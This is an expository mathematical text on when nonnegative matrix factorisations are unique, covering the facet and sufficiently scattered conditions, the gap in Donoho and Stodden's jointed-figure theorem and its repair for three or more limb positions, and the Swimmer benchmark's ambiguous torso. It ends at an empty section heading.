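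For more pixels, Donoho and Stodden used duality. The dual K* of a cone K is the set of all vectors ξ for which ξ₁x₁ + … + ξ_p x_p is at least zero for every x in K. Each nonzero ξ in the dual describes a flat boundary through the origin that has all of K on one side. Larger cones leave room for fewer such boundaries, so duality reverses inclusion: if K lies inside L, then L* lies inside K*. The argument needs three more facts:

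- The orthant is its own dual.
- A cone with p independent generators has a dual that also has p independent generators.
- Taking the dual twice gives back the original cone (if it is closed, as all the cones here are).

The dual of the ice-cream cone is a wider round cone:

C* = {ξ : ξ₁ + … + ξ_p ≥ ‖ξ‖}.

Each single-pixel vector e_j lies on the surface of C*, because its entries sum to 1 and its length is 1. In the three-pixel slice, C* is the circle through the three corners of the triangle.

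Suppose a cone K with p generators contains C and lies inside the orthant. Taking duals reverses inclusions, so K* contains the orthant and lies inside C*. In the three-pixel picture, K* is a triangle that contains the three corners of the outer triangle and lies inside the circle through them, so it must be the outer triangle itself.

The same reasoning works for any number of pixels. Each e_j belongs to K*, so it is a sum of generators of K* with non-negative multipliers, and these generators all lie in C*. Because C* is round, a vector on its surface, such as e_j, is never a sum of vectors in C* that point in other directions. So one generator of K* must point along e_j. This holds for each of the p pixels, and K* has only p generators, so the generators are the single pixels and K* is the orthant. The orthant is its own dual, so K is the orthant too.

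The cone generated by a finite set of images cannot be perfectly round, but it can contain a round cone C. Any cone that contains the images then also contains C. Later researchers turned this observation into the sufficiently scattered condition.

### The facet condition

Donoho and Stodden's main theorem concerns images of jointed figures, but their proof contains a more general result that uses the facets of the cone of parts. A facet is a side of this cone on which one part has weight zero, so a cone generated by r linearly independent parts has r facets. For r = 3, they appear in the slice as the three sides of a triangle.

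The facet condition requires that, for every part, r − 1 linearly independent data points lack that part. These points lie on the facet spanned by the other r − 1 parts. Because that facet can hold at most r − 1 independent points, they determine its position completely.

Suppose X = UV is an exact NMF of size r, with r at least 2. If the parts are separable and the facet condition holds, the factorisation is unique.

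Donoho and Stodden proved this by duality. The r − 1 independent images on a facet determine a flat boundary, which is an edge of both the dual of the data's cone and the dual of the parts' cone. The r facets give r such edges, which are enough to determine the dual of the parts' cone uniquely. We can also prove the result by counting, without duality.

First, the facet condition guarantees that X has rank r. The images on one facet include r − 1 linearly independent vectors. A second facet shares only r − 2 dimensions with the first, so at least one image on it lies outside the first facet and is linearly independent of those r − 1 vectors.

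Suppose X has another exact factorisation of size r, with new parts. Because X has rank r, the new parts are independent and are combinations of the old ones. Because the old parts are separable, these combinations have no negative coefficients.

An image that lacks old part j is a sum of new parts with positive weights. If one of those new parts contained any of old part j, the image would contain some of it too, since nothing cancels. Every new part used in the image must therefore lie on facet j. By assumption, r − 1 independent images lie on that facet. Building them takes at least r − 1 different new parts, so at least r − 1 of the new parts lie on facet j.

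This holds for each of the r facets, so there are at least r(r − 1) pairs of a new part and a facet it lies on. A new part can lie on at most r − 1 facets, because a part on all r facets would contain none of the old parts and would be zero. There are r new parts, so there are also at most r(r − 1) pairs. Every new part therefore lies on exactly r − 1 facets, which makes it a multiple of one old part. No two new parts are multiples of the same old part, because the new parts are independent. The new parts are therefore the old parts, reordered and rescaled, and the weights match as well.

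### One part at a time

Gillis and Rajkó proved a version of this result for a single part. Suppose X has rank r. If a part has a pixel that no other part uses, and r − 1 independent images lack that part, then its weights across the images are the same, up to scale, in every exact factorisation of size r. The other parts don't have to meet any conditions.

One of their examples, written here with images as rows, shows what happens if too few images lack the part. Take the three single pixels as parts. The images are (2, 2, 2), (1, 3, 1), (1, 1, 3) and (0, 2, 2). Only the last of these lacks part 1, but r − 1 is 2, so the requirement fails. A second exact factorisation does exist, with the parts (1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1):

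| Image | Sum of the alternative parts |
|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 0) + (1, 0, 2) |
| (1, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 3) | (1, 0, 2) + (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 2, 2) | 2·(0, 1, 1) |

Another of their examples adds a fifth image, (0, 1, 2). Like (0, 2, 2), it lacks part 1, and the two images are linearly independent, so the requirement now holds. The alternative parts cannot reproduce the new image, because the only one that is black at the first pixel is (0, 1, 1), and (0, 1, 2) is not a multiple of it. Every exact factorisation now gives part 1 the weights 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, up to scale.

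The part vector can still vary. If we replace (1, 0, 0) with (1, 0.5, 0.5) and keep the other two single pixels, we can reproduce all five images with the same weights for part 1. So we would know which images contain the part, and in what relative amounts, but not what it looks like. To determine the part vector as well, we would need to know more about the other parts, and the facet condition provides this by applying to all of them.

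### Six images on the sides of a triangle

The facet condition is easiest to see with three parts and three pixels. Let V be the identity matrix, so that the parts are the single pixels and the images are the same as their weights. Laurberg and colleagues study six rows that depend on a number α, with two rows on each side of the triangle:

| Missing part | Images on that side |
|---|---|
| Part 1 | (0, 1, α) and (0, α, 1) |
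| Part 2 | (1, 0, α) and (α, 0, 1) |
| Part 3 | (1, α, 0) and (α, 1, 0) |

The two images on each side are independent whenever 0 ≤ α < 1. The parts are separable, so the factorisation is unique for all these values. In the picture, if a triangle lies inside the outer triangle and contains two different points on one of the outer triangle's sides, it must have an edge along that side. This holds for all three sides, so the two triangles are the same.

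At α = 0, the images are the single pixels, and the weights are separable. As α grows, the images move from the corners towards the midpoints of the sides, and no image shows a part on its own. The images still surround the circle of the ice-cream cone up to α = 0.5. Beyond that they don't, but the factorisation remains unique. At α = 0.9, the region they span covers only about a third of the triangle.

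At α = 1, the two images on each side merge, leaving (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Each side now has only one image, so the facet condition fails. A smaller triangle can contain the images, because it can touch a side with a corner instead of an edge. Laurberg and colleagues note that there are then two possible sets of parts, the single pixels or the three images themselves.

These three images are the points where the ice-cream cone touches the sides of the triangle. The full circle also touches each side only once, but it allows only one triangle. The circle curves away from each side so gradually that no triangle that touches the contact point only with a corner can contain it.

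The change at α = 1 is abrupt for exact factorisations, but much less so for approximate ones. At α = 0.99, the exact factorisation is unique, but the parts (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) can still reproduce all six images with no entry off by more than 0.005. With measured data, we might not be able to tell the two answers apart.

The facet condition is sufficient for uniqueness here but not necessary. Laurberg and colleagues add a fourth image, (3, 1, 1), to the three midpoints, and the factorisation becomes unique, although each side still has only one image. The first pixel of (3, 1, 1) has more than half of the image's brightness, and no sum of the other three images has more than half of its brightness in one pixel, so those three can no longer serve as the parts.

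The six images also show why the parts must be non-negative. At α = 0.5, the generators (2, 2, −1), (2, −1, 2) and (−1, 2, 2) reproduce all six with non-negative weights. For example, (1, 0.5, 0) is one third of the first generator plus one sixth of the second. The triangle of these generators also has two images on each side, so we can rule it out only because it extends outside the orthant.

Abdolali and Gillis, who allow negative parts, look for the shape with the most data points on its facets. When r equals the rank, they require at least r distinct data points on every facet, one more than the minimum here. They use a similar arrangement of six points to show why two points per side may be too few.

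### The facet condition without separable parts

The images (5, 3, 2), (2, 5, 3) and (3, 2, 5) showed that separable parts are not enough without the facet condition. Gillis and Rajkó also give an example, with six images, six pixels and four parts, which shows that the facet condition is not enough without separable parts. We can picture it with a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners, four triangular faces and six edges. Each pixel stands for one edge, and each part consists of the pixels for the three edges that meet at one corner. Each pair of corners gives one image, which is the sum of their two parts.

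The facet condition holds because, for each corner, three images use only the other three corners and are independent. The matching condition for pixels also holds because, for each part, three pixels are black in it and their brightness values in the other three parts are independent. But each edge joins two corners, so every pixel is bright in two parts, and no part has a pixel that is bright in it alone.

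The factorisation is not unique. Instead of the three edges that meet at each corner, we can take the three edges around each face:

| | Parts | The image for corners 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| By corner | Edges 12, 13, 14 for corner 1; edges 12, 23, 24 for corner 2; and so on | Corner 1 plus corner 2 |
| By face | Edges 12, 13, 23 for face 123; edges 12, 14, 24 for face 124; and so on | Face 123 plus face 124 |

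Both sums give brightness 2 at edge 12, brightness 1 at edges 13, 14, 23 and 24, and brightness 0 at edge 34. The same exchange works for the other five images. To guarantee a single answer, the facet condition must therefore be combined with some further condition on the parts, even if the pixels satisfy a facet condition of their own.

This further condition can be weaker than separability. The parts (2, 2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 3) and (0, 2, 3, 1) gave a unique factorisation in an earlier example and satisfy the facet condition, although none has a pixel of its own. Donoho and Stodden's jointed figures, by contrast, have separable parts by construction, so their theorem depends on whether enough independent images lack each part.

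## Donoho and Stodden's theorem on jointed figures, its gap and its repair

The images in Donoho and Stodden's theorem show a figure with L limbs, each of which can take K positions. A stick figure whose two arms and two legs each have four positions has L = 4 and K = 4. A part is one limb in one position, so there are r = LK parts, or 16 for the stick figure. (Donoho and Stodden use the word "part" for the limb and "articulation" for its position.)

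The images obey three rules:

- **Generative model.** Every image is a sum of parts with non-negative weights, and no part has a negative entry.
- **Separability.** Each part has a pixel of its own, with brightness 1 in that part and 0 in all the others.
- **Complete factorial sampling.** The data contain all K^L images in which the limbs take every combination of positions.

Each limb is in exactly one position in every image. In Donoho and Stodden's proof, a part that is present has weight 1, so each row of U contains L ones and zeros elsewhere. A set of images like this is a factorial family.

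The span of the parts is the set of all their combinations with coefficients of any sign. According to the theorem, only one cone with LK generators in this span contains all the images and lies inside the non-negative orthant. According to a corollary, which drops the restriction to the span, any exact NMF of size LK recovers the true parts, up to order and scale.

Donoho and Stodden's proof contains an error, and their theorem is false when limbs have only two positions. It is true for three or more positions, but this takes a different proof. The corollary needs a further condition, which many jointed figures don't meet. Later researchers treated the theorem as settled. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011), for instance, credits Donoho and Stodden with a proof that separability and some other conditions make the factorisation unique.

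### The Swimmer test

Donoho and Stodden tested their theory on a set of images they called Swimmer, which has since become a common benchmark for NMF programs. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows a 12-pixel torso in the centre with four 6-pixel limbs. Each limb can be in one of four positions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 images.

Donoho and Stodden ran Lee and Seung's program on these images, and the 16 parts it found agreed well with the 16 limb images. Several parts also contained traces of the torso, which they called ghosts. They had expected some contamination, because the torso appears in every image and belongs to no limb, which breaks their rules. They considered this deviation minor.

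A successful run doesn't establish uniqueness, so that claim depends on the proof.

### Too few independent images

The proof relies on the facet condition, which requires, for each part, r − 1 linearly independent images that lack it. For Swimmer, r − 1 is 15. Each part is a limb in a given position and is absent from 192 of the 256 images, but few of those 192 are linearly independent.

For example, take four images that differ only in the left arm, which is up or down, and the right leg, which is bent or straight. Then

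(up, bent) + (down, straight) = (up, straight) + (down, bent),

because both sides contain each of the two arm positions once and each of the two leg positions once. Any three of these images therefore determine the fourth.

For any L and K, the K weights of each limb add up to 1 in every image, so all L limbs have the same total. This gives L − 1 linear equations that the LK weights always satisfy, so the rank of X, which is the number of linearly independent images, is at most LK − (L − 1) = L(K − 1) + 1.

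The rank reaches this limit. From any starting image, we can move one of the L limbs to any of its K − 1 other positions and leave the rest in place, which gives L(K − 1) new images. Each new image has a bright pixel that is dark in the starting image and in all the other new images, so all L(K − 1) + 1 images are linearly independent.

On a facet, one limb has only K − 1 positions left, which reduces the number of independent images by one.

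| | Formula | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | LK | 16 |
| Rank of X | L(K − 1) + 1 | 13 |
| Independent images that the proof needs on each facet | LK − 1 | 15 |
| Independent images that each facet contains | L(K − 1) | 12 |

Each facet is short by L − 1 independent images. Collecting more images of the same kind would not help, because the data already contain every combination of positions.

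The torso doesn't change the rank of Swimmer, because a torso pixel has brightness 1 in every image, and so does the sum of four pixels that each belong to a different position of the same limb. Gillis and Luce (2013), in *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization*, also give the rank as 13, for a copy of Swimmer with 220 pixels per image. One of the algorithms they tested, the successive projection algorithm, chooses one pixel at a time and subtracts from the others whatever a multiple of it can account for. After 13 steps nothing remained in any pixel, so the algorithm could not find 16 parts.

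### The error in the proof

Donoho and Stodden tried to find the r − 1 independent points on each facet by averaging images. For example, on the facet that lacks the first limb in position 1, their point for the second limb in position 2 is the average of all images with the second limb in position 2 and the first limb not in position 1. They claimed that, among the pixels that belong to only one part, this average is 1 at those of the second limb in position 2 and 0 at the rest.

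For Swimmer, the average covers 48 images, and its actual brightness at these pixels is:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limb 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Limb 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limb 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Limb 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Averaging spreads the other limbs over their positions but doesn't remove them, because every image contains each of them in some position. The claim would require the 15 averages on a facet to be linearly independent, but averages are linear combinations of the images, so at most 12 of the 15 can be.

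### Two positions are not enough

In *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, Pan and Doshi-Velez show that the theorem itself can fail. Their counterexample has two limbs with two positions each, and every part is a single pixel:

| | Limb 1, position 1 | Limb 1, position 2 | Limb 2, position 1 | Limb 2, position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
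| Image 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Image 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These are the four two-by-two-pixel pictures from the discussion of non-negative rank, in a different order. The top left and bottom right pixels are the two positions of one limb, and the other two pixels are the positions of the other.

All three rules hold with r = 4, but this table has the two exact factorisations of size 4 that we saw earlier. One is X = X·I, with the single pixels as parts, and the other is X = I·X, with the whole images as parts, where I is the 4 by 4 identity matrix. The single pixels span the four-dimensional space, so requiring the parts to lie in that span doesn't exclude the second factorisation.

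The same thing happens whenever two limbs have two positions each, however many pixels they cover and however many other limbs the figure has. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two positions of one limb, and b₁ and b₂ those of the other. We can replace these four parts with the four combinations

a₁ + b₁, a₁ + b₂, a₂ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂.

Every image contains exactly one of these combinations, so we can build it by giving that combination weight 1 and leaving the other limbs as they were. The number of parts doesn't change, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2.

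A figure with four two-position limbs therefore has at least ten exact factorisations of size 8. One keeps all the limbs separate, six merge one pair of limbs, and three merge the limbs into two pairs, so that every part shows two limbs.

With three positions per limb, merging two limbs would replace six parts with nine. This suggests that the theorem might hold for K of at least 3. Pan and Doshi-Velez add the condition K > 2 when they restate the theorem, but they don't give a proof that it is enough.

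### A proof for two limbs

We can prove this for two limbs by counting. Let a₁, …, a_K be the positions of the first limb and b₁, …, b_K those of the second. The images are the K² sums aᵢ + bⱼ. Suppose that 2K new parts, all within the span of the old ones, also reproduce every image.

Because the old parts are separable, each new part is a nonnegative combination of old parts. Nothing can cancel, so a new part used in the image aᵢ + bⱼ can contain only aᵢ and bⱼ. Every new part that is used therefore shows either one limb in one position or a particular pair of positions. A part that shows a pair can be used only in the image with that pair.

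Suppose that s positions of the first limb and t positions of the second have no single-limb part among the new parts. The other positions account for at least (K − s) + (K − t) new parts. Any image that shows a missing position needs a pair part of its own, because nothing else can supply that position. There are sK images with a missing position of the first limb and tK with a missing position of the second. This counts the st images with both twice, so the number of pair parts is at least sK + tK − st. Altogether, we need at least

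(K − s) + (K − t) + sK + tK − st = 2K + (K − 1)(s + t) − st

new parts. Since s and t are at most K, the product st is at most K(s + t)/2. The total is therefore at least 2K + (K/2 − 1)(s + t). If K is 3 or more, this exceeds 2K unless s and t are both zero. So no single-limb part is missing, and these parts already account for all 2K new parts. The new parts are the old ones up to order and scale, and the weights match because the parts are linearly independent.

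The formula also shows what goes wrong with two positions:

| Missing single-limb parts | Parts needed for K = 2 | Parts needed for K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| One position of one limb | 5 | 8 |
| One position of each limb | 5 | 9 |
| All positions of one limb | 6 | 12 |
| All positions of both limbs | 4 | 9 |

For K = 2, we can use at most four parts, and two rows of the table meet this limit. So there are exactly two factorisations within the span, one into single-limb parts and one into whole images. For K = 3, we can use at most six parts, and only the first row meets this limit.

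### Any number of limbs

A similar count works for more limbs, but it relies on the fact that no set of fewer than LK parts can build a factorial family. This fact comes from the geometry of polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as polygons and cubes.

The K positions of one limb correspond to the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for two positions, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. If every combination of limb positions is allowed, the combinations correspond to the corners of the product of these simplices. For example, two limbs with two positions each give the corners of a square.

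The non-negative rank of a polytope is the smallest number of sides that another polytope can have and still project onto it. Yannakakis proved that this equals the non-negative rank of the table of distances from each corner to each side. For a product of simplices, this table is U. Grande, Padrol and Sanyal (2016) proved in *Extension complexity and realization spaces of hypersimplices* that taking the product with a K-cornered simplex adds exactly K to the non-negative rank. With L limbs, the non-negative rank of U is therefore LK. The pixels that belong to single parts form a copy of U inside X, so X needs at least LK parts.

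*Extension complexity is not additive under Cartesian products* (Liu, 2026) shows that non-negative ranks don't always add up in this way. One polytope in the paper has non-negative rank 40, but its product with itself has non-negative rank 79 rather than 80. The result for simplices still holds, and only that case is needed for the limbs.

Now suppose that K is at least 3 and that LK new parts within the span of the old ones reproduce all the images. As before, each new part is a sum of old parts. A new part used in an image can contain only limb positions that appear in that image, so it contains at most one position of each limb.

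For one limb, say the left arm, let m be the number of new parts that don't contain it, not counting parts that no image uses. The images with the arm in a given position can use only these m parts and the parts that contain the arm in that position. If we ignore the arm, these images are a factorial family of the other L − 1 limbs, so they need at least (L − 1)K parts.

We show that m is at least (L − 1)K. Suppose m falls short of this by d, where d is at least 1. Each arm position must then appear in at least d new parts to make up the difference. It must also appear in at least two new parts. If it appeared in only one, every image with the arm in that position would have to use that part. These images have only the arm in common, so the part would show the arm alone. The m parts without the arm would then have to produce all the other limbs, but m parts are too few.

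The number of new parts would therefore be at least

(L − 1)K − d + K·max(d, 2).

If d = 1, this is (L − 1)K + 2K − 1. If d is 2 or more, it is (L − 1)K + (K − 1)d, which is at least (L − 1)K + 2K − 2. Both exceed LK when K is at least 3, so m cannot fall short.

At least (L − 1)K new parts therefore don't contain the arm, which leaves at most K parts for its K positions. Each position appears in exactly one of them, and that part shows only the arm. The same is true of every limb, so every new part is one of the original parts. This means Donoho and Stodden's theorem is correct for any number of limbs with three or more positions each, even though the facet condition fails for every factorial family with at least two limbs.

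### Parts outside the span

The corollary is stronger than the theorem because it also covers parts outside the span of the true ones. The difference matters here because r exceeds the rank of X by L − 1, so another factorisation could use parts from a different span.

We can see what can change by first keeping only one pixel from each part, chosen so that it belongs to no other part. The reduced table is a factorial family whose parts are single pixels. These parts span the whole reduced space, so the theorem applies to every exact factorisation of the reduced table. When K is at least 3, every exact NMF of the full images therefore has the same weights, and its parts have the same values at the chosen pixels.

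Only the other pixels can differ. By comparing two images that differ only in the position of one limb, we can see how much brighter or darker each pixel is in the new position than in the old one. The data therefore determine the differences between a limb's positions, but not the overall level. We can add an amount c to a pixel in all K positions of one limb and subtract c from the same pixel in all K positions of another. Every image contains each limb exactly once, so the two changes cancel.

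Non-negativity allows this only if the second limb has brightness to subtract at that pixel in every one of its positions. The corollary is therefore true exactly when K is at least 3 and no limb has a pixel that is bright in all K of its positions. If there is such a pixel, the figure has infinitely many exact factorisations. Pan and Doshi-Velez state this as a theorem, but their printed condition only requires the brightness to be at least zero, which is true of any pixel. Their proof uses brightness above zero. It also relies on the previously unproved case K > 2 of Donoho and Stodden's theorem, which the counting argument proves.

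In one of their examples, two limbs have three positions each, and an extra pixel has brightness 1 in all nine images. The pixel can have brightness 1 − t in every position of the first limb and t in every position of the second, for any t from 0 to 1.

The pixel's brightness can vary between positions. If it is 3, 1 and 2 in the three positions of a limb, we can transfer up to 1 unit from each position to another limb. Transferring the full unit leaves 2, 0 and 1. Real joints would often create pixels like this. An arm that turns about a fixed shoulder covers the shoulder in every position, so we cannot tell from the images whether the shoulder belongs to the arm or to a leg.

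### What happens to the torso

The Swimmer torso is made of such pixels. With 16 parts, all of its brightness must go into the limb images, and each limb must carry the same share in all four of its positions. For each of the 12 torso pixels, we can choose the shares of three limbs within limits, and the fourth limb gets the remainder. Three free shares for each of 12 pixels give the exact factorisations at least 36 free parameters. The ghosts Donoho and Stodden saw show how their run happened to divide the torso.

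Other programs divide it differently. *Automatic Relevance Determination in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the β-Divergence* (2011) describes tests on a noisy version of Swimmer, using methods that estimate the number of parts. One method consistently estimated 16 parts over a wide range of settings. Another shared the torso equally among the four limbs. In Gillis and Luce's factorisation, each limb image also contains a quarter of the torso, and they point out that these quarters are not unique.

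The non-negative rank of Swimmer is 16, as Gillis and Luce state, because sharing the torso among the limbs gives an exact factorisation with 16 parts. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) counts the torso as a separate part and gives the rank as 17, because an exact factorisation with one torso and 16 limb images exists. But this only shows that 17 parts are enough. In the 2025 experiments, the program shared the torso among 16 limb images even when it was allowed 17 parts.

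*Sum-of-norms regularized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2024) reports a method that separates the torso by adding a penalty to the error and allowing up to 50 parts at the start. On Swimmer, it recovered the torso and the 16 limb images, while the remaining parts together represented noise. A person would probably choose this factorisation too, but the method found it because of the penalty, since factorisations that share the torso among the limbs fit the images equally well.

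If we only want the limbs, we can remove the ambiguity before factorising. Pan and Doshi-Velez note that preprocessing would normally remove a pixel that never changes. More generally, we can subtract each pixel's lowest brightness across all the images. Because every combination of positions occurs, this lowest value is the sum of the amounts that the limbs could exchange at that pixel. After the subtraction, for each pixel, every limb has at least one position in which it adds no brightness to it, so the factorisation is unique for K of at least 3. We then know how each pixel changes as a limb moves, but we still can't tell how much of the subtracted brightness belongs to each limb.

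Without this step, there are infinitely many factorisations, but for K of at least 3 they all give the same limb positions for each image. Their parts are also the same at every pixel that no limb covers in all its positions.

### When limbs can be missing

The facet condition fails for a factorial family because every limb is always present with the same weight. If each of the r parts can instead be present or absent, and all 2^r combinations occur, the condition holds because the images that lack a given part include r − 1 images that each show just one of the other parts. With separable parts, the factorisation is then unique whether the limbs have two positions or more. The rank of X also equals r, which rules out parts outside the span.

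The parts don't have to appear on their own. Suppose that each image shows exactly two of the stick figure's four limbs, and that each limb shown is in one of its four positions. There are six pairs of limbs and 16 combinations of positions for each pair, so this set has 96 images, compared with 256 in Swimmer. If u, v and w are parts from three different limbs, then

(u + v) + (u + w) − (v + w) = 2u.

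Every part is therefore in the span of the images. We can choose v and w so that neither is the part missing from a given facet, so each facet has the 15 independent images it needs. A limb still can't be in two positions at once in this set, so this exclusion does not by itself break the facet condition.

Varying the brightness works too. We can keep all four limbs in every image but add copies in which one limb is twice as bright. Subtracting the original from its copy leaves that limb alone, so the images on each facet again span all the other parts. This also works for figures with two positions per limb, even though no image shows a limb by itself.

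An always-present torso would still make the factorisation non-unique in all these cases. Suppose we treat the torso as a part with weight 1 in every image. We can add a fraction c of the torso to every limb part and reduce the torso's own weight in each image by c times the total weight of the limbs in that image. The sum is unchanged, and no weight becomes negative if c is small enough. To rule out these ghosts through the facet condition, the data would also need r − 1 independent images without the torso, where r now includes the torso.

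## Weaker conditions that still give uniqueness, and conditions that rule it out

The torso in the Swimmer dataset appears in every image, so the images don't determine how much of it belongs to a limb. The same problem arises whenever one part appears in every image that contains another. Checking for this can show that many factorisations are not unique, without any geometry.

### Nested supports

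The support of a part vector is the set of pixels where it is bright, and the support of a part's weights is the set of images that contain the part. Gillis and Rajkó state that the factorisation can be unique only if no part's support contains another's, in either V or U. Researchers have rediscovered this necessary condition several times.

To see why, suppose part 1 is bright wherever part 2 is bright. We can then subtract a small multiple ε of part 2 from part 1 without making any pixel negative. Every image that contains part 1 loses a little of part 2, and we restore it by raising the weight of part 2. If u₁ and u₂ are the columns of U that hold the weights of the two parts, then

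u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = u₁(v₁ − εv₂) + (u₂ + εu₁)v₂.

For example, the part (2, 3, 1) is bright at both pixels where (0, 1, 1) is bright. With ε = 1, it becomes (2, 2, 0):

| Image | Weights of (2, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Weights of (2, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 2, 2) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| (2, 4, 2) | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Both factorisations are exact, and every ε between 0 and 1 gives another.

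The same exchange works with the factors swapped. If part 1 appears in every image that contains part 2, as "animal" would appear in every image that contains "dog", part 2 can take on some of part 1, just as a limb picks up a ghost of the torso:

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = (u₁ − εu₂)v₁ + u₂(v₂ + εv₁).

It follows that, with two or more parts, every part in a unique factorisation must be black in at least one pixel and absent from at least one image, since otherwise its support would contain those of all the others. This excludes some of the best-known uses of NMF. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, note that the spectra of materials in satellite images are always dense, meaning they have few or no zeros. If the spectra have no zeros at all, non-negativity alone never determines them uniquely, even if every material has a pure pixel.

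Wang and Yuan give some evidence of how often uniqueness fails because of a problem between two parts. Of the random sparse factorisations they generated for tables with three indices and five components, 5,621 failed their uniqueness criterion. In 5,497 of these, they could build another exact factorisation by changing only two components, either by merging them or by an exchange between nested supports. Ordinary tables may behave differently, but checking pairs of parts takes little computation and is a sensible first step.

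Passing the test guarantees uniqueness only for r = 2. For example, the images (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), with the single pixels as parts, pass the test because neither factor has nested supports. But this factorisation is not unique, because the images themselves can also serve as the parts, as shown earlier.

### When one factor is separable

Laurberg and colleagues looked for a sufficient condition that is only slightly stronger than the support test. They call the weights boundary close if, for any two parts, some image contains the first but not the second. For a finite table, this is the support test for U. The weights are strongly boundary close if we can also number the parts so that, for each n from 1 to r − 1,

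- r − n images lack part n, and
- the weights of these images on the later parts n + 1, …, r are linearly independent.

The first part must therefore be missing from r − 1 independent images, as in the facet condition. The second has to be missing from only r − 2 such images, the third from r − 3, and so on.

They prove that the factorisation is unique if one factor is separable and the other is strongly boundary close. They call the first condition "sufficiently spread", which means the same as separable for a finite table. Their proof is technical because it also covers infinite sets of images. For a finite table with separable parts, we can extend the counting argument for the facet condition.

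Since the parts are separable, any new parts are sums of the old ones. The r − 1 independent images that lack old part 1 need at least r − 1 new parts that also lack it, so only one new part can contain old part 1. For every other old part j, some image contains part 1 but not part j. That image must use the one new part that contains part 1, so that new part cannot contain part j either. It is therefore old part 1 alone. The remaining new parts don't contain old part 1, so we can ignore it and repeat the argument for part 2, and then for the rest. The argument for part 2 needs only r − 2 images.

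With single pixels as parts, the images (0, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have a unique factorisation even though they fail the facet condition. They fail it because only one image lacks part 2 and only one lacks part 3. But two linearly independent images lack part 1, and the image that lacks part 2 contains part 3. The weights are therefore strongly boundary close, which makes the factorisation unique.

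Laurberg and colleagues call their theorem a stronger version of Donoho and Stodden's. It is stronger than the result based on the facet condition, which Donoho and Stodden used in their proof, but it does not cover the jointed figures in Donoho and Stodden's theorem. Laurberg and colleagues assume that r equals the rank of X, and strongly boundary close weights always have rank r. A factorial family with at least two limbs has rank below r, so it still needs the separate argument for limbs with three or more positions.

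### The sufficiently scattered condition

Neither factor has to be separable if both are spread widely enough. For r = 3, we can see how this works by describing each image by its weights instead of its pixels. After rescaling, the weights are a point in a triangle whose corners are the three parts. A new part is a combination of the old ones, so it is also a point in the same plane. It can lie outside the triangle as long as none of its pixels is negative. No point outside meets this condition if the parts are separable, but otherwise some points beyond the sides do, and another triangle might extend to them.

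The sufficiently scattered condition applies to a set of vectors with r non-negative entries. For U, these are its rows, one per image. For V, they are its columns, one per pixel, each listing the pixel's brightness in the r parts. The vectors are sufficiently scattered if they meet two requirements:

1. Their cone contains the ice-cream cone C = {x : x₁ + … + x_r ≥ √(r − 1)·‖x‖}.
2. If the cone of the columns of an orthogonal matrix Q contains all the vectors, then Q is a permutation matrix. (The columns of an orthogonal matrix have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.)

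For r = 3, the first requirement is that the points surround the circle inscribed in the triangle. Given the first requirement, the second means that a copy of the triangle rotated about its centre contains all the points only if it coincides with the original.

Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved in 2014 that the factorisation is unique if r equals the rank of X and both U and V are sufficiently scattered. According to Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, this was the first result to relax separability for both factors.

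For r = 3, we can prove it by comparing areas. Any new triangle must contain the images, which surround the inscribed circle, and its corners must have non-negative brightness at every pixel. Because the pixels also surround an inscribed circle, duality implies that these corners lie inside the circle through the three old parts. The new triangle therefore contains the small circle and lies inside the large one, which has twice the radius. The smallest triangle around the small circle and the largest triangle inside the large one are both equilateral and have the same area, so the new triangle must have that area and be equilateral. It is therefore the old triangle rotated about its centre, and the second requirement rules out every rotation that changes it. The argument uses the second requirement only for U, so V needs to meet only the first.

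The second requirement matters in the tetrahedron example, where each image is the sum of two of the four parts. The six images are the corners of an octahedron that contains the sphere inscribed in the tetrahedron, so the first requirement holds. But the octahedron also fits inside a second tetrahedron, the reflection of the first through its centre, which gives the parts by face.

The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker than separability, but it still requires many exact zeros. Gillis and Rajkó point out that each part needs at least r − 1 zeros in a sufficiently scattered factor. Lee and Seung used 49 parts, so if both factors were sufficiently scattered, each part would have to be absent from at least 48 photographs and black in at least 48 of the 361 pixels. For each part, r − 1 of the vectors with these zeros must also be linearly independent, so every sufficiently scattered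 factor satisfies the facet condition.

Checking whether a given factor is sufficiently scattered is hard in general. The cone of the rows of U fails to contain C exactly when some flat boundary has all the rows on one side but cuts through C. We can describe such a boundary by a vector ξ, scaled so that its entries add up to one. It cuts through C if the length of ξ is greater than 1. The first requirement therefore comes down to finding the longest vector ξ that satisfies

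Uξ ≥ 0 and ξ₁ + … + ξ_r = 1.

The longest one lies at a corner of the region that these conditions define, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with r. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. We may therefore have a factorisation that satisfies the theorem and be unable to confirm it.

### Six images and six pixels

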